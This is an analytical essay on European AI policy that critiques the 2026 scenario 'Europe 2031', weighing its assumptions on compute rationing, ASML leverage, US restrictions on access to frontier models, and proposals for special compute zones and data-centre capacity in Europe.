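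A date as distant as 2045 also makes it harder to see how soon policies are needed. The whole window for AGI in the Centre for Future Generations' study with RAND Europe lies before then. The CEPS experts worried that jobs could disappear faster than governments could respond, but they gave their policies no dates. Whether Europe gets a single capital market in 2029 or 2036 makes little difference by 2045, but it would matter to a start-up that needs money in 2027. Timing also matters for the Commission's plan to triple the EU's data centre capacity, which would take five to seven years, according to Science Business in *Europe 2031 scenario offers stark message about consequences of European inaction*.

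Looking far ahead still has good reasons behind it. Pension systems, schools and tax laws change slowly, and a child who starts school at six in 2026 will be 25 in 2045. Europe's population will also age over that time, which is much easier to predict than AI. And people may find it easier to agree on how to share the profits of automation before they know who will receive them.

Short outlooks can neglect problems that take longer to solve. The appliedAI Institute treats Europe's dependence on foreign chips and cloud services as fixed because nobody can end it in 36 months. If every three-year outlook did the same, there would never be a right time to start reducing that dependence. The institute partly avoids this by including more European computing capacity among its measures, although much of it would arrive after 2029. *The Artificial Intelligence Revolution by 2035* (Barichella, 2026),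 a Jacques Delors Institute study on keeping AI under human control, uses an intermediate horizon of nine years.

The two approaches would work better together. A long-term study can identify what Europe will need, and subtracting the time each reform takes gives the latest year to begin. If a new tax system takes eight years and has to be ready when AGI arrives, governments should start between 2022 and 2032, depending on when AGI arrives, which means they are already late if it arrives early.

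### The case for studying adoption

Even if Europe never builds a leading model, it can decide how well it uses the models available to it. The appliedAI Institute argues that this will affect Europe's position over the next three years more than attempts to end its dependence on foreign AI, which would take longer. It says 13.5 per cent of EU companies use AI, compared with 41 per cent of large ones. Large public IT purchases often take 12 to 24 months. If AI keeps improving at its recent pace, the tasks it can handle will be about eleven times as long after 24 months, so a ministry could receive a system that is already out of date. Faster purchasing would help in any of these futures, including one in which AI progress plateaus.

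The main objection is that adoption creates dependence. In "White Flag Festival", Trump's ultimatum works because Europeans already rely on American technology. Suppose AI saves a hospital 5 per cent of its budget each year, and losing it without warning would cost 20 per cent. Adoption saves money on average as long as the chance of a cut-off is below 25 per cent a year (5/20). If the hospital could switch to another model quickly and lose only 5 per cent, it would break even if it were cut off every year.

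A government has more reason than a single hospital to pay for the ability to switch AI suppliers, because a foreign power that can cut off all hospitals at once can demand something in return for access. The CEPS experts suggested compulsory interoperability, which would make it easier to replace one supplier's AI with another's. Gomes and colleagues want European governments to pool their orders for chips and cloud services and favour European suppliers. This could give hospitals somewhere to run a replacement model, probably at a higher price, but they would still need a good model that no foreign government could withdraw.

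## Europe as laggard: the story told in Europe 2031

In *Europe 2031*, the US government first rations American AI to most of Europe and then threatens to cut it off, while Europeans have no adequate replacement. Seven European authors published the story on 11 June 2026. The next day, the real US government ordered Anthropic to stop foreigners from using its two newest models.

### Who wrote it, and why as fiction

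Europe 2031's *About* (2026) introduces the group behind the scenario. Daan Juijn and Alex Petropoulos work for Arq Foundation, a Brussels think tank that wants to prepare Europe for transformative AI. Michiel Bakker, who teaches at MIT and does research at Google DeepMind, helped write the Dutch national AI plan with Stan van Baarsen. Philip Fox works on AI policy at the KIRA Center in Berlin, and Lily Stelling works on technical AI governance at Oxford. Judith Dada is a venture capital investor who also advises the German government. She was already planning a scenario about Europe when the others, who had the same plan, found her through her posts on X. The writer Tom Chivers turned their draft into a story of about 18,000 words.

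The authors did most of the work in their free time. Arq Foundation covered costs such as the website and translations, and the group took no money from the AI industry. Some members have ties to the industry, Bakker through DeepMind and Dada through her investments, but everyone took part in a personal capacity. The story portrays American AI companies unfavourably, although the authors also want Europe to invite them to build data centres.

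*Europe 2031* credits *AI 2027* as a major inspiration and thanks Daniel Kokotajlo and Thomas Larsen, though the two projects have no formal connection. It adopts the format of dated episodes with invented companies, where Atlas is the leading American company, Zimo the Chinese one and Helios the European one. AI progress is much slower than in *AI 2027*, where OpenBrain has superintelligence by April 2028 at the latest. In *Europe 2031*, AI systems learn on the job only from 2030, and a year later Chinese leaders still see superintelligence as on the horizon. The slower pace leaves time for Europe's economy to decline and for ASML's machines to matter.

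Juijn told Science Business that the aim of *Europe 2031* was to engage people emotionally and "wake up the European continent". He had already tried non-fiction as a co-author of *Europe and the Geopolitics of AGI*, which draws on some 300 sources. *Europe 2031* states that its storyline is not meant as a prediction, or as a way to hide from criticism behind fiction. Still, readers of a story have to find its assumptions for themselves.

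### The part that happened

Everything in the story up to June 2026 is real except the private lives of Caroline Dubois, the Commission official, and her friend Christian Vogt, a German who runs an AI start-up in San Francisco. After that, Juijn and colleagues write, "we start speculating".

The scenario's account of real events begins in January 2025 with R1, a cheap and capable model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. A few weeks later, at a summit in Paris, the Commission announces €200 billion for AI, most of it existing money or hoped-for private investment. In August, OpenAI's GPT-5 disappoints, and talk of an AI bubble spreads. That winter, software developers begin to hand most of their coding to AI agents. The Pentagon tries to blacklist Anthropic for refusing to drop two limits on military use. Anthropic's Mythos model then shows how good AI has become at finding security flaws.

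The events are real, but the evidence that Europe misread them comes mostly from fictional characters. When Sam Altman and Donald Trump announce vast data centres on stage, one of Caroline's colleagues takes this as a reason to suspect that AI doesn't need them. Her director says "bubble" three times in one meeting. Such conversations surely took place, but a reader can't tell how typical they were. Ursula von der Leyen said in 2025 that AI might approach human reasoning within a year, which doesn't fit the picture of a Commission that had noticed nothing.

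Europe 2031 also mentions Nvidia's agreement to invest $100 billion in OpenAI, but this was only a letter of intent, and Nvidia later invested about $30 billion instead. Caroline's colleagues, who compare such circular deals to the financial products behind the 2008 crash, were right about this one. The story counters their comparison with Anthropic's revenue, which it puts at about $1 billion in 2024 and on course for an annual rate of $100 billion by the end of 2026. The smaller Nvidia investment didn't leave OpenAI short of money either, since it raised $122 billion in a single round in March 2026.

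### From a slogan to an ultimatum

The chain of causes in Europe 2031 starts when European policymakers conclude from DeepSeek's R1 that clever engineering can replace compute. Europe 2031 argues that each makes the other more valuable, because a company with more chips can test more ideas and gains more from each one that works. DeepSeek's next major model, V4, supports this argument. It took about eighteen months and trailed the American frontier by at least six months, and DeepSeek lacked the chips to serve it widely.

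This assumption would break if a discovery let small clusters match large ones. A steady supply of free models only six months behind the best ones would also break it, though less dramatically, since many users could live with that gap. Europe 2031 rules out the second possibility in June 2027, when the United States and China both restrict open releases. China's stated reason is social stability. But Beijing also benefits when free Chinese models take customers from American companies, so China's restriction is one of the less plausible steps in the plot.

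In September 2026 the French president and the German chancellor hold a summit in Strasbourg. Their technical advisers want to free data centre builders from nearly all regulation, but their political advisers warn that this could bring down both governments. The leaders choose a popular alternative, and the Commission proposes that critical public services run entirely on European cloud and AI software by 2032. Several countries begin to switch long before the deadline.

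This step assumes that officials will buy much worse products years before they have to. An exemption until a European product met a set standard would prevent most of the damage, as would letting officials keep a second contract with an American company. The Commission's actual proposal, presented a week before the story came out, is milder. According to Science Business, it sorts public uses of cloud and AI into four levels by risk, sets the strictest sovereignty requirements for the most sensitive ones, and leaves room for American cloud companies to expand.

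In summer 2027 Zimo publishes a model that can hack as well as Mythos. Criminals use it to lock hospitals, universities and regional governments out of their own systems. The public bodies that bought only European AI suffer most, because Helios is far behind Atlas in cyberdefence. Anthropic had expected open models to reach this level within six to twelve months of April 2026, so Europe 2031 gives defenders slightly more time than Anthropic did.

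The weak point here is the idea that each institution needs its own frontier model to defend itself. If an American company uses Mythos to find and fix a flaw in an operating system, a hospital in Lisbon gets the same fix through an ordinary update. The update doesn't help hospitals with old software or slow IT departments, which are the main victims in the story. A wave of attacks is therefore plausible, but whether a hospital keeps its software up to date might matter more than whose AI it bought.

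In Europe 2031, demand for AI has outgrown the supply of chips by April 2029, and Washington rations access to AI by country. Tier 1, which includes Britain, Japan and the Netherlands, keeps unrestricted commercial access. Tier 3, which includes China and Russia, gets none. Most of Europe is in Tier 2 with about 80 other countries, and no American company may sell more than 25 per cent of its frontier AI services to Tier 2 as a whole. European customers alone already use nearly a quarter of these services, so Europe 2031 projects that their supply will fall by about half.

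That estimate holds only if the other Tier 2 countries are very large users. If Europeans used 24 per cent and the others 10, a proportional cut in the total from 34 to 25 per cent would mean Europe lost about a quarter of its supply. Europe would lose half only if the others used as much as it does. The more important assumption is the chip shortage. American companies accept the rule because they can sell every chip-hour at home. If chips were plentiful, they would lose a great deal of money and have reason to fight the rule.

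The EU then considers using its Anti-Coercion Instrument, a law that allows trade retaliation against economic blackmail. The most painful option would restrict ASML's exports and services to American chip factories. The proposal falls short of a qualified majority because the Netherlands, Ireland, Poland and the three Baltic states oppose it and Italy abstains.

It should have passed on those numbers. A qualified majority normally requires 55 per cent of the member states, representing 65 per cent of the EU's population. The other 20 states make up 74 per cent of the members and about 72 per cent of the population. At least one more big country, such as Spain, would have to refuse for it to fail. That could easily happen under American pressure, but *Europe 2031* doesn't mention it.

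In 2030 Atlas wants factories to build robots in. It offers to buy Germany's largest carmaker, now nearly bankrupt from Chinese competition and worth only €18 billion. Berlin blocks the sale. Within three days of a call from Atlas's chief executive, the White House puts very high tariffs on European cars, and three weeks later the sale goes ahead disguised as a partnership. American companies soon make about ten more such purchases.

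Europe could have made a counter-offer for at least the first sale, although Juijn and colleagues write that it has "no plausible counter-offer". In November 2028 the Commission in the story announces a €20 billion fund for photonics and other long shots, which would have covered the whole price. Owning the carmaker wouldn't end its losses, and saving eleven companies would cost far more, but a government that expected the offers could choose two or three firms to keep. The takeovers also depend on Berlin giving in to tariffs that the rest of the EU could have answered jointly.

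Meanwhile tax revenue falls, welfare costs rise, and France's debt payments pass 12 per cent of its budget. Investors begin to doubt the euro, and Chinese state funds lend to Portugal, Greece and a Spanish region. In March 2031 the US vice president calls the Dutch, German and French leaders. Washington wants a controlling vote in ASML, and in return offers investment and an annual payment to every European, which might start at €100 each, or about €45 billion across the EU. If they refuse, Europe drops to Tier 3. China threatens to restrict rare earths and robots if they accept.

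The threat works only if the United States can hold out longer than Europe. Elsewhere, Europe 2031 stresses how hard ASML is to replace. Its machines have 100,000 parts and more than 5,000 suppliers, and improving even one part takes a specialist with years of experience. It is therefore a little surprising that American and Taiwanese engineers can keep the machines running by themselves. But they may only need to do so for a few months if European companies would be in serious trouble within weeks.

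The story never reveals what the Europeans decide. Caroline advises taking the American deal, and three years later she says only that Europe handled ASML badly.

Some of these episodes matter more to the story than others. Washington could ration AI in 2029 even if the ransomware attacks had never happened. But most of what follows would be much harder to believe without the chip shortage or the ban on open models, because Europeans would have sellers competing for their business or free models to use instead.

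### How a constant delay becomes a growing gap

In January 2028 Helios is still about eighteen months behind Atlas, which *Europe 2031* calls "a kind of victory". Assuming that the lag stays constant takes some optimism, given that the compute gap between Europe and the United States grows from about 16 GW to over 200 GW during the story, according to Schaefer (2026) in *Europe's doomsday AI scenario comes alive*. Even with a constant lag, the difference between what the two companies' models can do grows.

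If the length of the tasks AI can complete doubles every *d* months, the leader can complete tasks 2^(L/d) times as long as a follower *L* months behind. With METR's doubling time of seven months and a delay of eighteen months, the leader's tasks are about six times as long. That ratio stays constant, but the difference in hours grows. When the leader can do six-hour tasks, the follower can do one-hour tasks, a difference of 5 hours. By the time the leader reaches 60 hours, the follower has reached ten, and the difference is 50 hours.

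If progress also speeds up, the ratio grows too. With a doubling time of four months, the same delay makes the leader's tasks about 23 times as long. This is closer to what happens in the story, where AI agents increasingly do the research that produces the next model. By November 2028 American companies make algorithmic progress more than twice as fast as people could alone. Helios has too few chips to do the same and no access to the best American models for its own research. After that the delay itself grows, reaching almost two years by May 2029.

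How much the gap matters depends on what people use AI for. A company that needs one-hour tasks done well will be satisfied once Helios can do them, however far ahead Atlas is. The gap matters much more to those in direct competition. A law firm in Milan loses clients to an American rival whose AI handles Italian, French and German law at once, and a security team needs to keep up with whatever its attackers use. Europe 2031 takes most of its examples from this second kind of work. If AI progress plateaued, the gap would close, since Helios would reach Atlas's level eighteen months later.

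So far AI is progressing faster than in Europe 2031. In the story, AI is automating mathematics by January 2028 and reliably finishing research projects of several days that August. Actual AI was already well on the way to both by late 2026.

### Foreign access to American models in 2026

When Anthropic held back the first Mythos model in April 2026, it gave access to a small group of partners, most of them large American companies, so they could fix their software. Later that spring it wanted to add about 70 organisations, many of them European. The White House objected, citing security. Juijn and colleagues add that it also objected because Anthropic's compute was limited and more partners would leave less of it for the US government.

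On 2 June President Trump signed an executive order on frontier models. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that the order sets up a voluntary system in which developers offer the government their most capable models for up to 30 days before releasing them to trusted partners. In *Europe 2031*, Caroline thinks Europe can survive a 30-day delay, but she worries more about Washington's say in who those partners are.

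A week later Anthropic released two versions of a new model: Claude Fable 5, which had strong safeguards and was open to everyone, and Claude Mythos 5, which had fewer and was limited to selected partners in cyberdefence. On 12 June the US government ordered the company to suspend access to both for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the order covered foreign governments and companies as well as individuals. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) said that it also covered the company's own foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationalities in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone, including Americans.

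The immediate cause was a report by Amazon researchers who had found a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic considered the finding minor, added a filter against it and negotiated. On 26 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick allowed Mythos 5 for "certain trusted partners", according to a letter quoted by Fortune (2026). All were American organisations. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, after 18 days, and Fable 5 was back worldwide on 1 July, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).

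Europeans waited longer for Mythos 5. Euronews' *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, months later* (2026) reports that ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, had access by 10 September, three months after the release. BDM's *Après cinq mois de négociations, l'UE accède enfin à Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports five months of negotiations, counting from the first Mythos model in April. ENISA is also testing OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

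Europe 2031 predicted something like this, but later. In its scenario, the best American cyber models reach Europe two to six months after their US release, but this doesn't happen until 2027, and Washington doesn't restrict access by country until 2029. The real delay of three months falls within that range, but part of it came from talks between the EU and Anthropic, so it can't be attributed entirely to American policy.

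The June order also differs from the fictional rule in important ways. It made no exception for close allies, so Britain, whose AI Security Institute had helped to test Fable 5's safeguards, was no better off than France. The stated reason was security, and a shortage of chips played no part. Europeans could still use all of Anthropic's other models. The order also hit American customers, which gave people in the United States a reason to want it lifted. A rule based on the customer's country would be easier to apply and would spare American customers, so the next restriction could well last longer.

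European governments don't appear to have played any part in ending the block. Anthropic settled it by promising to look for security risks, report malicious use and work with the US government on rules for future models. Lutnick kept the right to restore the controls. Anthropic has since committed to giving US agencies early access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security. OpenAI also limited GPT-5.6 to vetted partners at the government's request. The EU gained access to one important model, but it has no assurance that it will get access to the next one.

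### Reception and objections

Schaefer spoke to about a dozen people who work closely on European AI policy and reported that the story had spread widely on social media and was the talk of Brussels tech circles by late June. With some caveats, those people confirmed the cultural distance between Brussels and Silicon Valley. Juijn thought the story matched what some Europeans already felt about Brussels. "For many people, we said the quiet part out loud," he said. Nicole Lemke of the think tank Interface agreed that European policy debates had dismissed competition at the frontier without admitting how big a bet that was. After the June block, some members of parliament in Europe called Washington's power a "kill switch" and demanded AI sovereignty. Juijn and his co-authors distrust the word "sovereignty" most, because they think politicians use it for inferior European products. Tim Hwang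 wrote a parody of the story, which suggests that it was well known.

Giorgos Verdi of the Open Markets Institute found it unfair to portray EU policymakers as out of touch. Verdi told Schaefer that they understand the technology well, even though they may not be engineers. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute felt that Europe 2031 left out the successes, such as the code of practice for general-purpose models and progress towards a single set of company rules for the whole EU.

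Europe 2031 also supports the code of practice and blames incentives rather than individual officials. It argues that consensus and careful procedure served a union of 27 countries well in calmer times but are too slow for AI. Events so far partly support each side. The real plan for public cloud services is more careful than the fictional one, and the EU did eventually get Mythos 5. But that took five months, during which Anthropic replaced the model the EU had first requested.

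Sarah Weiler, a PhD researcher who studies foreign policy under uncertainty, made a broader criticism. In *Europe 2031: A Response, and Call for Open-Ended Inquiry*, she accepts that the story is plausible but calls the choice of it arbitrary, because someone else could write an equally plausible one in which improvements at the frontier quickly spread to cheaper models, so that losing the newest American AI does Europe little harm. Weiler also thinks *Europe 2031* takes competition between countries for granted and neglects the conflict between a few very powerful companies and everyone else.

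In the comments under Weiler's post, a reader called pmanen objects to picturing AI as a race. A race ranks countries on a single list, so Europe's large market, skilled workers and industry seem worthless unless they move it up that list. Europe gets on better with both the United States and China than those two do with each other, which might be a strength. And ASML, the one company both powers need, ends up as something for Washington to seize when it could have been Europe's best source of leverage.

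The objection is partly unfair, because the story contains two contests. America leads in software and China in robots, and neither has clearly won by 2034. Europe also arguably gets something in return for ASML, since the Netherlands is in Tier 1 while most of the EU is not. But pmanen is right that the story depends on three things being true together: lacking the best model ruins an economy, no other supplier is close enough to limit the damage, and AI stays short of a superintelligence that makes economic competition irrelevant. The second looks doubtful for now, since the best Chinese open-weight models are only some months behind.

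One defender of the scenario in the same discussion compared it to a fire alarm, which nobody expects to do the job of a fire-safety report. Europe 2031 (2026) responds to the charge of narrowness by explaining that it deliberately left out most other AI risks, even though its authors think some could lead to human extinction, because a Europe without power couldn't reduce those risks either. Weiler answers that how Europe gains power matters, because helping American companies expand may speed up the development Europe would later want to slow down.

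## Testing Europe 2031's remedy: compute on European soil

*Europe 2031* ends with Washington threatening to cut Europe off from AI that its economy can't do without. To prevent this, Juijn and colleagues want far more AI data centres in Europe, including many that American companies would own. Partnerships with these companies would have to keep the sites under European jurisdiction and guarantee Europe access to frontier AI. The target is for Europe to have 15 per cent of the world's AI compute by 2031, three times its present share.

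### How American data centres could restrain Washington

The argument depends on the chip shortage in the story, which lets American companies sell at home any capacity that Washington stops them from selling to Europe. If many of their chips stood in Europe, European governments could respond by cutting off their electricity. The companies would then lose those chips' output, so rationing Europe would no longer free up capacity for American customers. In the epilogue by Juijn and colleagues, Caroline Dubois thinks a share of 15 or perhaps 20 per cent would have been enough to deter Washington.

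A share of 15 per cent is also about what Europeans would need. In the story, American companies run 70 per cent of the world's AI compute, and Europeans use nearly a quarter of the frontier AI services those companies sell. If the companies used every chip to serve customers, serving Europeans would take about 17 per cent of the world's compute (0.7 × 0.24). The figure would be lower in practice, because the companies also need chips for research.

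Caroline argues that American companies would come to Europe more for speed than for subsidies, because opening one data centre a month earlier can be worth billions to them. Juijn told Science Business that he would prefer European owners and sustainable power for all the new sites, but this was "just not feasible anymore". He sees the American sites as an interim solution while Europe builds up its own cloud companies.

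Market conditions partly support his view. According to ICLE's *AI and the European Union's Digital-Sovereignty Trap* (2026), a paper from an American law and economics think tank, AI laboratories and large cloud companies have already reserved the most advanced capacity in multi-year deals. Smaller European buyers have to accept whatever price they are offered. Europe may find it easier to persuade the laboratories and cloud companies to build there than to outbid them.

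### Special compute zones

Data centres would get the quick permits in special compute zones, areas where a government has decided in advance that it wants AI data centres. The Centre for Future Generations had proposed the zones to the European Commission before the story appeared, in *AI data centres in Europe*, and Juijn, who worked there, helped write its later explanation, *Special Compute Zones*.

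Today a developer in most EU countries applies to several authorities, often one after another, for land-use, environmental and construction approvals and a grid connection. The Centre says in one passage that this usually takes more than 24 months, and in another that it often takes more than 48. In a zone, the developer would apply for everything through a single online portal. The authorities would have 90 days to check that the application was complete and 180 days to make a final decision. If they missed the deadline, the project would count as approved.

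Any project that met published conditions, such as limits on noise and water use, would get automatic approval. The government would carry out the main environmental assessment for the whole zone beforehand. Spain did something similar for solar power in 2022, and by one estimate this halved permitting times.

Each zone would start with at least 200 MW of electrical capacity and grow to between 500 and 1,000 MW by 2030. The Centre recommends old coal power stations as sites, because they often have grid connections of that size and lie away from housing. Operators would have to work towards matching their consumption with carbon-free electricity every hour, although they could also use gas at first.

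The plan also includes a chip deal with Washington. The EU would help pay for technology that verifies a chip's location, so that American officials could check that nobody had smuggled the chip to China. In return, all EU countries would get the same access to American chips.

The zones would fall well short of the target in *Europe 2031*. If all 27 EU countries opened one zone of 1,000 MW, Europe would gain 27 GW, about half of what it needs to reach 15 per cent. The Centre wants larger countries to open more than one zone, but it also wants to let small countries build less. Permits take three months in the story, compared with six for the zones.

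### What 15 per cent amounts to

Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* puts the world's AI compute at 373 GW in 2031, so 15 per cent is about 56 GW. Frederike Kaltheuner, who published a critique of the scenario in July 2026, uses 55 GW, which implies a world total of 367 GW. Drawing 55 GW continuously for a year would consume 482 terawatt-hours (TWh). According to Kaltheuner, that is slightly more than Germany's electricity consumption in 2024.

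The table repeats the calculation for a share of 5 per cent and for a world total half as large.

| World AI compute in 2031 | Europe's share | Capacity in Europe | Electricity per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 373 GW | 15% | 56 GW | 490 TWh |
| 373 GW | 5% | 19 GW | 163 TWh |
| 187 GW | 15% | 28 GW | 245 TWh |
| 187 GW | 5% | 9 GW | 82 TWh |

These figures would be lower in practice because data centres don't always run at full power. But cooling and other equipment would add a fifth or more if the gigawatts cover only the computing hardware.

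Juijn and colleagues expect Europe to have almost 21 GW of data-centre capacity by 2031 even without a change of policy, slightly more than 5 per cent of the world total. At full power, these data centres would use 184 TWh a year, more than a third of the electricity in Kaltheuner's comparison. Juijn and colleagues' plan would add about 300 TWh.

Even the 21 GW forecast may be too high, because it assumes companies will build most of what they have announced. Fluidstack has already dropped a planned gigawatt site near Paris. According to the website AI World, the forecast could also count the same project twice if a planned Dutch site becomes one of the EU's publicly backed gigafactories.

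To grow from about 2 GW at the end of 2026 to 56 GW, Europe would have to nearly double its capacity every year for five years. It would need more than forty sites as big as the largest in the United States today. Some would lie outside the EU, since the forecast puts 9 per cent of Europe's compute in Norway by 2031 and includes a large site in Britain. Compute "under European jurisdiction" would therefore be subject to several legal systems, and the governments involved might not act together.

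A world total half as large is quite plausible. Schaubroeck (2026), in *Sovereign AI*, cites the consultancy McKinsey's central forecast that data centres of all kinds will need about 220 GW in 2030, some 70 per cent of it, or 154 GW, for AI. Another year of growth at the rate Juijn and colleagues expect for 2031 would bring the AI share to about 190 GW, almost exactly half their figure. The forecast in Roland Berger's *Data center study 2026* (2026) is more cautious still, at nearly 350 GW for all data centres by 2035, a little under 60 per cent of it for AI.

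Juijn and colleagues check their forecast against the number of EUV machines that could be making chips by then. This shows that factories could plausibly produce enough chips, but not that anyone will pay for them. McKinsey's forecast also accounts for demand. A smaller world total would make the 15 per cent target much easier to reach. It might also mean that the chip shortage that causes rationing in the story never happens.

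### Energy, money and land

Kaltheuner shares the scenario's frustration with slow EU policy but thinks its remedy is expensive and might not work. She points out that Europe isn't on course to cover even its current electricity consumption with renewables. Without an equal amount of new clean power and storage, the new data centres would set back Europe's climate targets.

The forecast contains a partial answer. Chip factories are already working close to their limit, so a data centre in Europe would mostly replace one elsewhere rather than add to the world total. Juijn and colleagues would put much of the new capacity near Nordic hydropower, French nuclear plants and Spanish or Portuguese solar farms. World emissions might even fall if the alternative was a gas-powered site in the United States. But electricity that a data centre takes from a French nuclear plant can't go to anyone else,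 so Europe would still need new power stations, and households could face higher prices until it had them.

If every site in Europe replaces one elsewhere, other countries must have less capacity. In the forecast, the United States loses about 9 percentage points of its share, China loses 1.5 and everyone else loses a little. The US loss is about 34 GW of the 373 GW total, more than the whole world had at the start of 2026. Washington seems unlikely to give up that much capacity during a shortage, particularly if Europeans had said they wanted it as leverage. Because the US government can restrict chip exports, the plan would need US cooperation for several years before it offered Europe any protection from US pressure.

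Kaltheuner adds that Europe would compete for chips with Canada, Japan and South Korea, the countries Juijn and colleagues want as allies. Europe starts behind on electricity prices, grid access and permits, so she expects American companies to demand tax breaks, looser environmental rules and guaranteed power, as they do from American states. The zones would help with permits and grid connections but wouldn't make electricity cheap.

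Kaltheuner cites a figure of $4 to 8 trillion for investment in AI infrastructure by 2031. Europe would need about 16 per cent of the world's new capacity, which would cost roughly $600 billion to $1.3 trillion at the average price. American companies would pay for a large part of this capacity, but they would own that part.

Local opposition may be as hard to overcome as the cost. *Ireland is Helping Shape a Data Center Boom* (Wade, 2026) reports that thousands of people marched in Dublin in early November 2026 to demand a moratorium on large new data centres, while others protested in Helsinki, Amsterdam, Paris and Zaragoza. AI Policy Bulletin (2026) reported that local opposition in the United States blocked or delayed at least 75 projects in the first three months of 2026. The zones could make opposition worse, because residents would have only about three months to challenge a project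 before construction could begin. AI Policy Bulletin contributor Salvatore d'Ambrosio suggests giving towns a say, a share of the benefits and enforceable commitments.

### Could Europe use a site that it doesn't own?

A European government could switch off an American data centre by ordering the grid operator to disconnect it. If American companies owned 40 of the 56 GW in Europe and another 220 GW at home, losing all their European data centres would cut their compute by about 15 per cent. That would hurt them during a shortage, but Europeans would also lose the AI that ran there.

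The threat is therefore most believable after Washington has cut Europe off. The companies would then be using the European sites for American customers or their own research, and Europeans would lose nothing more by disconnecting the sites. If Washington only reduced the supply, as in the story's rationing, a complete shutdown would deprive European hospitals and companies of the half they still had.

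How well switching sites off works also depends on Washington's motive. In the story, Washington wants the computing time for Americans, and Europe could withhold it. The real American order of June 2026 was about security and covered foreigners everywhere, so it would have applied to Europeans even if the servers were in France. Europe could still have threatened to close American data centres on its soil, but few governments would do so over two Anthropic models that were available again within three weeks.

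Running a seized site would be much harder than closing it. The chips and cooling would still be there, but the owner could delete the model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, before anyone arrived. Any copy left behind would probably be encrypted. The Centre for Future Generations requires encryption in even the most basic of its three security levels for the zones, so protection against thieves would also keep the weights from European governments. The site would also need people who knew its software, and updates and spare parts from American suppliers. Without new chips, it might be useful for a few years but would fall steadily further behind.

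Europeans could load another model instead. Kaltheuner notes that open-weight models such as GLM 5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, come close to the best American ones on many tests, and that the same hardware could run them. By Epoch AI's measure, they trailed the frontier by only three to four months on average. With a gap that small, a seized data centre would be quite valuable. In *Europe 2031*, however, the United States and China stop releasing such models in 2027, so by 2029 the best ones available would be two years old.

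The story's one other option is to let the European company Helios use the seized capacity. In May 2029 Helios has far more customers than its chips can serve, and although its models are almost two years behind, they would be better than nothing. It is therefore odd that the recommendations write off European competition in large language models, because the threat to take over American sites is much stronger if Europe has its own model to run on them.

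In *What Europe 2031 gets wrong*, Max von Thun thinks the arrangement would give leverage to Washington instead. American companies already control 70 per cent of Europe's cloud infrastructure, and he expects them to obey the White House whenever its orders conflict with European law. According to Science Business, the Commission also warns in its proposal that "sovereign" services from American companies remain exposed to foreign laws and disruption. Kaltheuner makes the same point about guaranteed access, arguing that no contract would have prevented the routine executive decision through which Washington rations AI in the story.

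The plan also conflicts with itself, because the more believable Europe's threat to seize or close data centres is, the less willing American companies will be to build them there. They would probably ask for legal protection against seizure or closure. Europe could ask for something less alarming, such as a contract that reserves part of each site for European customers, or European co-owners who control the power supply and employ the staff. Neither would give Europe the model weights. A copy kept by a neutral party would, but Washington would be unlikely to allow this for the most capable American models.

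Von Thun would rather use access to the European market as leverage. He cites an analysis that found AI companies limited to the United States would have to earn an average of $2,400 a month from each of 70 million office workers, or about $2 trillion a year, to spare their investors heavy losses. Juijn replies in effect that this works only while the companies need more customers. If compute becomes very scarce, he told Science Business, they will have little reason to keep serving Europe.

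Both arguments can be right, because they apply to different market conditions. When chips are scarce, American companies can do without European customers but would miss 40 GW of capacity. The reverse is true when chips are plentiful, because they can then replace the capacity. In late 2026 AI companies are still short of compute in many places, which favours Juijn's argument for now. Europe doesn't know which market it will face in 2031, so it has some reason to keep both options.

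### Whose models would run there?

Kaltheuner's broadest objection is that Europe would be building computing capacity for other companies' products. Ordinary cloud services run on different and much cheaper hardware than the largest AI models, so a government that needs more storage or web servers doesn't need 56 GW of AI chips. The target is that large because of expected demand for a few American companies' models. EuroStack, a campaign for European digital infrastructure, adds that customers who want the best of these models also get American cloud services, because the two are bundled.

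She also doubts that Europe would gain more from these models than it gave up to get them. The scenario assumes that AI spreads through the economy within years, that the best models keep a large lead and that their users keep much of the profit. If cheaper models catch up, Europe would have made large concessions for something that anyone could buy. If they don't, a few companies could raise prices once European businesses had organised their work around these models.

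These risks are real, but they are stronger objections to the terms on which the data centres would be built than to the data centres themselves. A data centre that can run any large model would still be useful if open-weight models caught up, and probably more so, because Europeans could then use it without American permission. Much would depend on whether European companies could rent the chips directly or only buy AI services from the owner. Kaltheuner wants public buyers to insist that they can change suppliers and to give European cloud companies enough orders to justify buying AI chips. Europe could do this at any scale and start before any zone opened.

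She also asks what Europe would lose if it acted on the scenario and the scenario was wrong. The loss varies a lot between measures. Europe would lose little by speeding up permits if demand disappointed, since companies would build less. Spending public money on chips is riskier because chips lose value within a few years, whereas power lines and clean power stations would remain useful for decades. A government that isn't sure about 373 GW could therefore begin with permits and the grid, and leave most of the spending on chips to companies.

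### The EU's technology sovereignty package

On 3 June 2026, eight days before *Europe 2031* came out, the European Commission presented its own plan. Its announcement, *Commission proposes tech sovereignty package to strengthen Europe's digital autonomy and resilience* (2026), lists two draft laws, the Chips Act 2.0 and the Cloud and AI Development Act, along with strategies for open-source software and for AI in the energy system. The Cloud and AI Development Act would create areas with faster permits for data centres, much like the special compute zones, and triple the EU's data centre capacity within five to seven years.

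The Commission hopes to raise €200 billion for data centres by 2036, €120 billion for chips and €100 billion for cloud services, AI and gigafactories. Open Future's *European Technological Sovereignty Package* (2026) notes that most of this is money the EU aims to attract rather than money it has. Juijn called the data centre plans "too little, too late" because American cloud companies spend about €200 billion every quarter.

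The two plans also use different measures, as one counts data centres of all kinds and the other only AI compute. Europe's data centres had about 14.8 GW in 2025, so tripling them would add roughly 30 GW. Even if every new site ran AI, Europe would have about 32 GW of AI compute, well short of 56 GW. Kaltheuner criticises the Commission for not saying what kind of capacity it wants. Without the new law, Europe's share of global data centre capacity may well shrink. Data Centre Review's *Europe's share of global data centre capacity set to fall by 2030* reports that Roland Berger predicts a fall from 13 to about 10 per cent.

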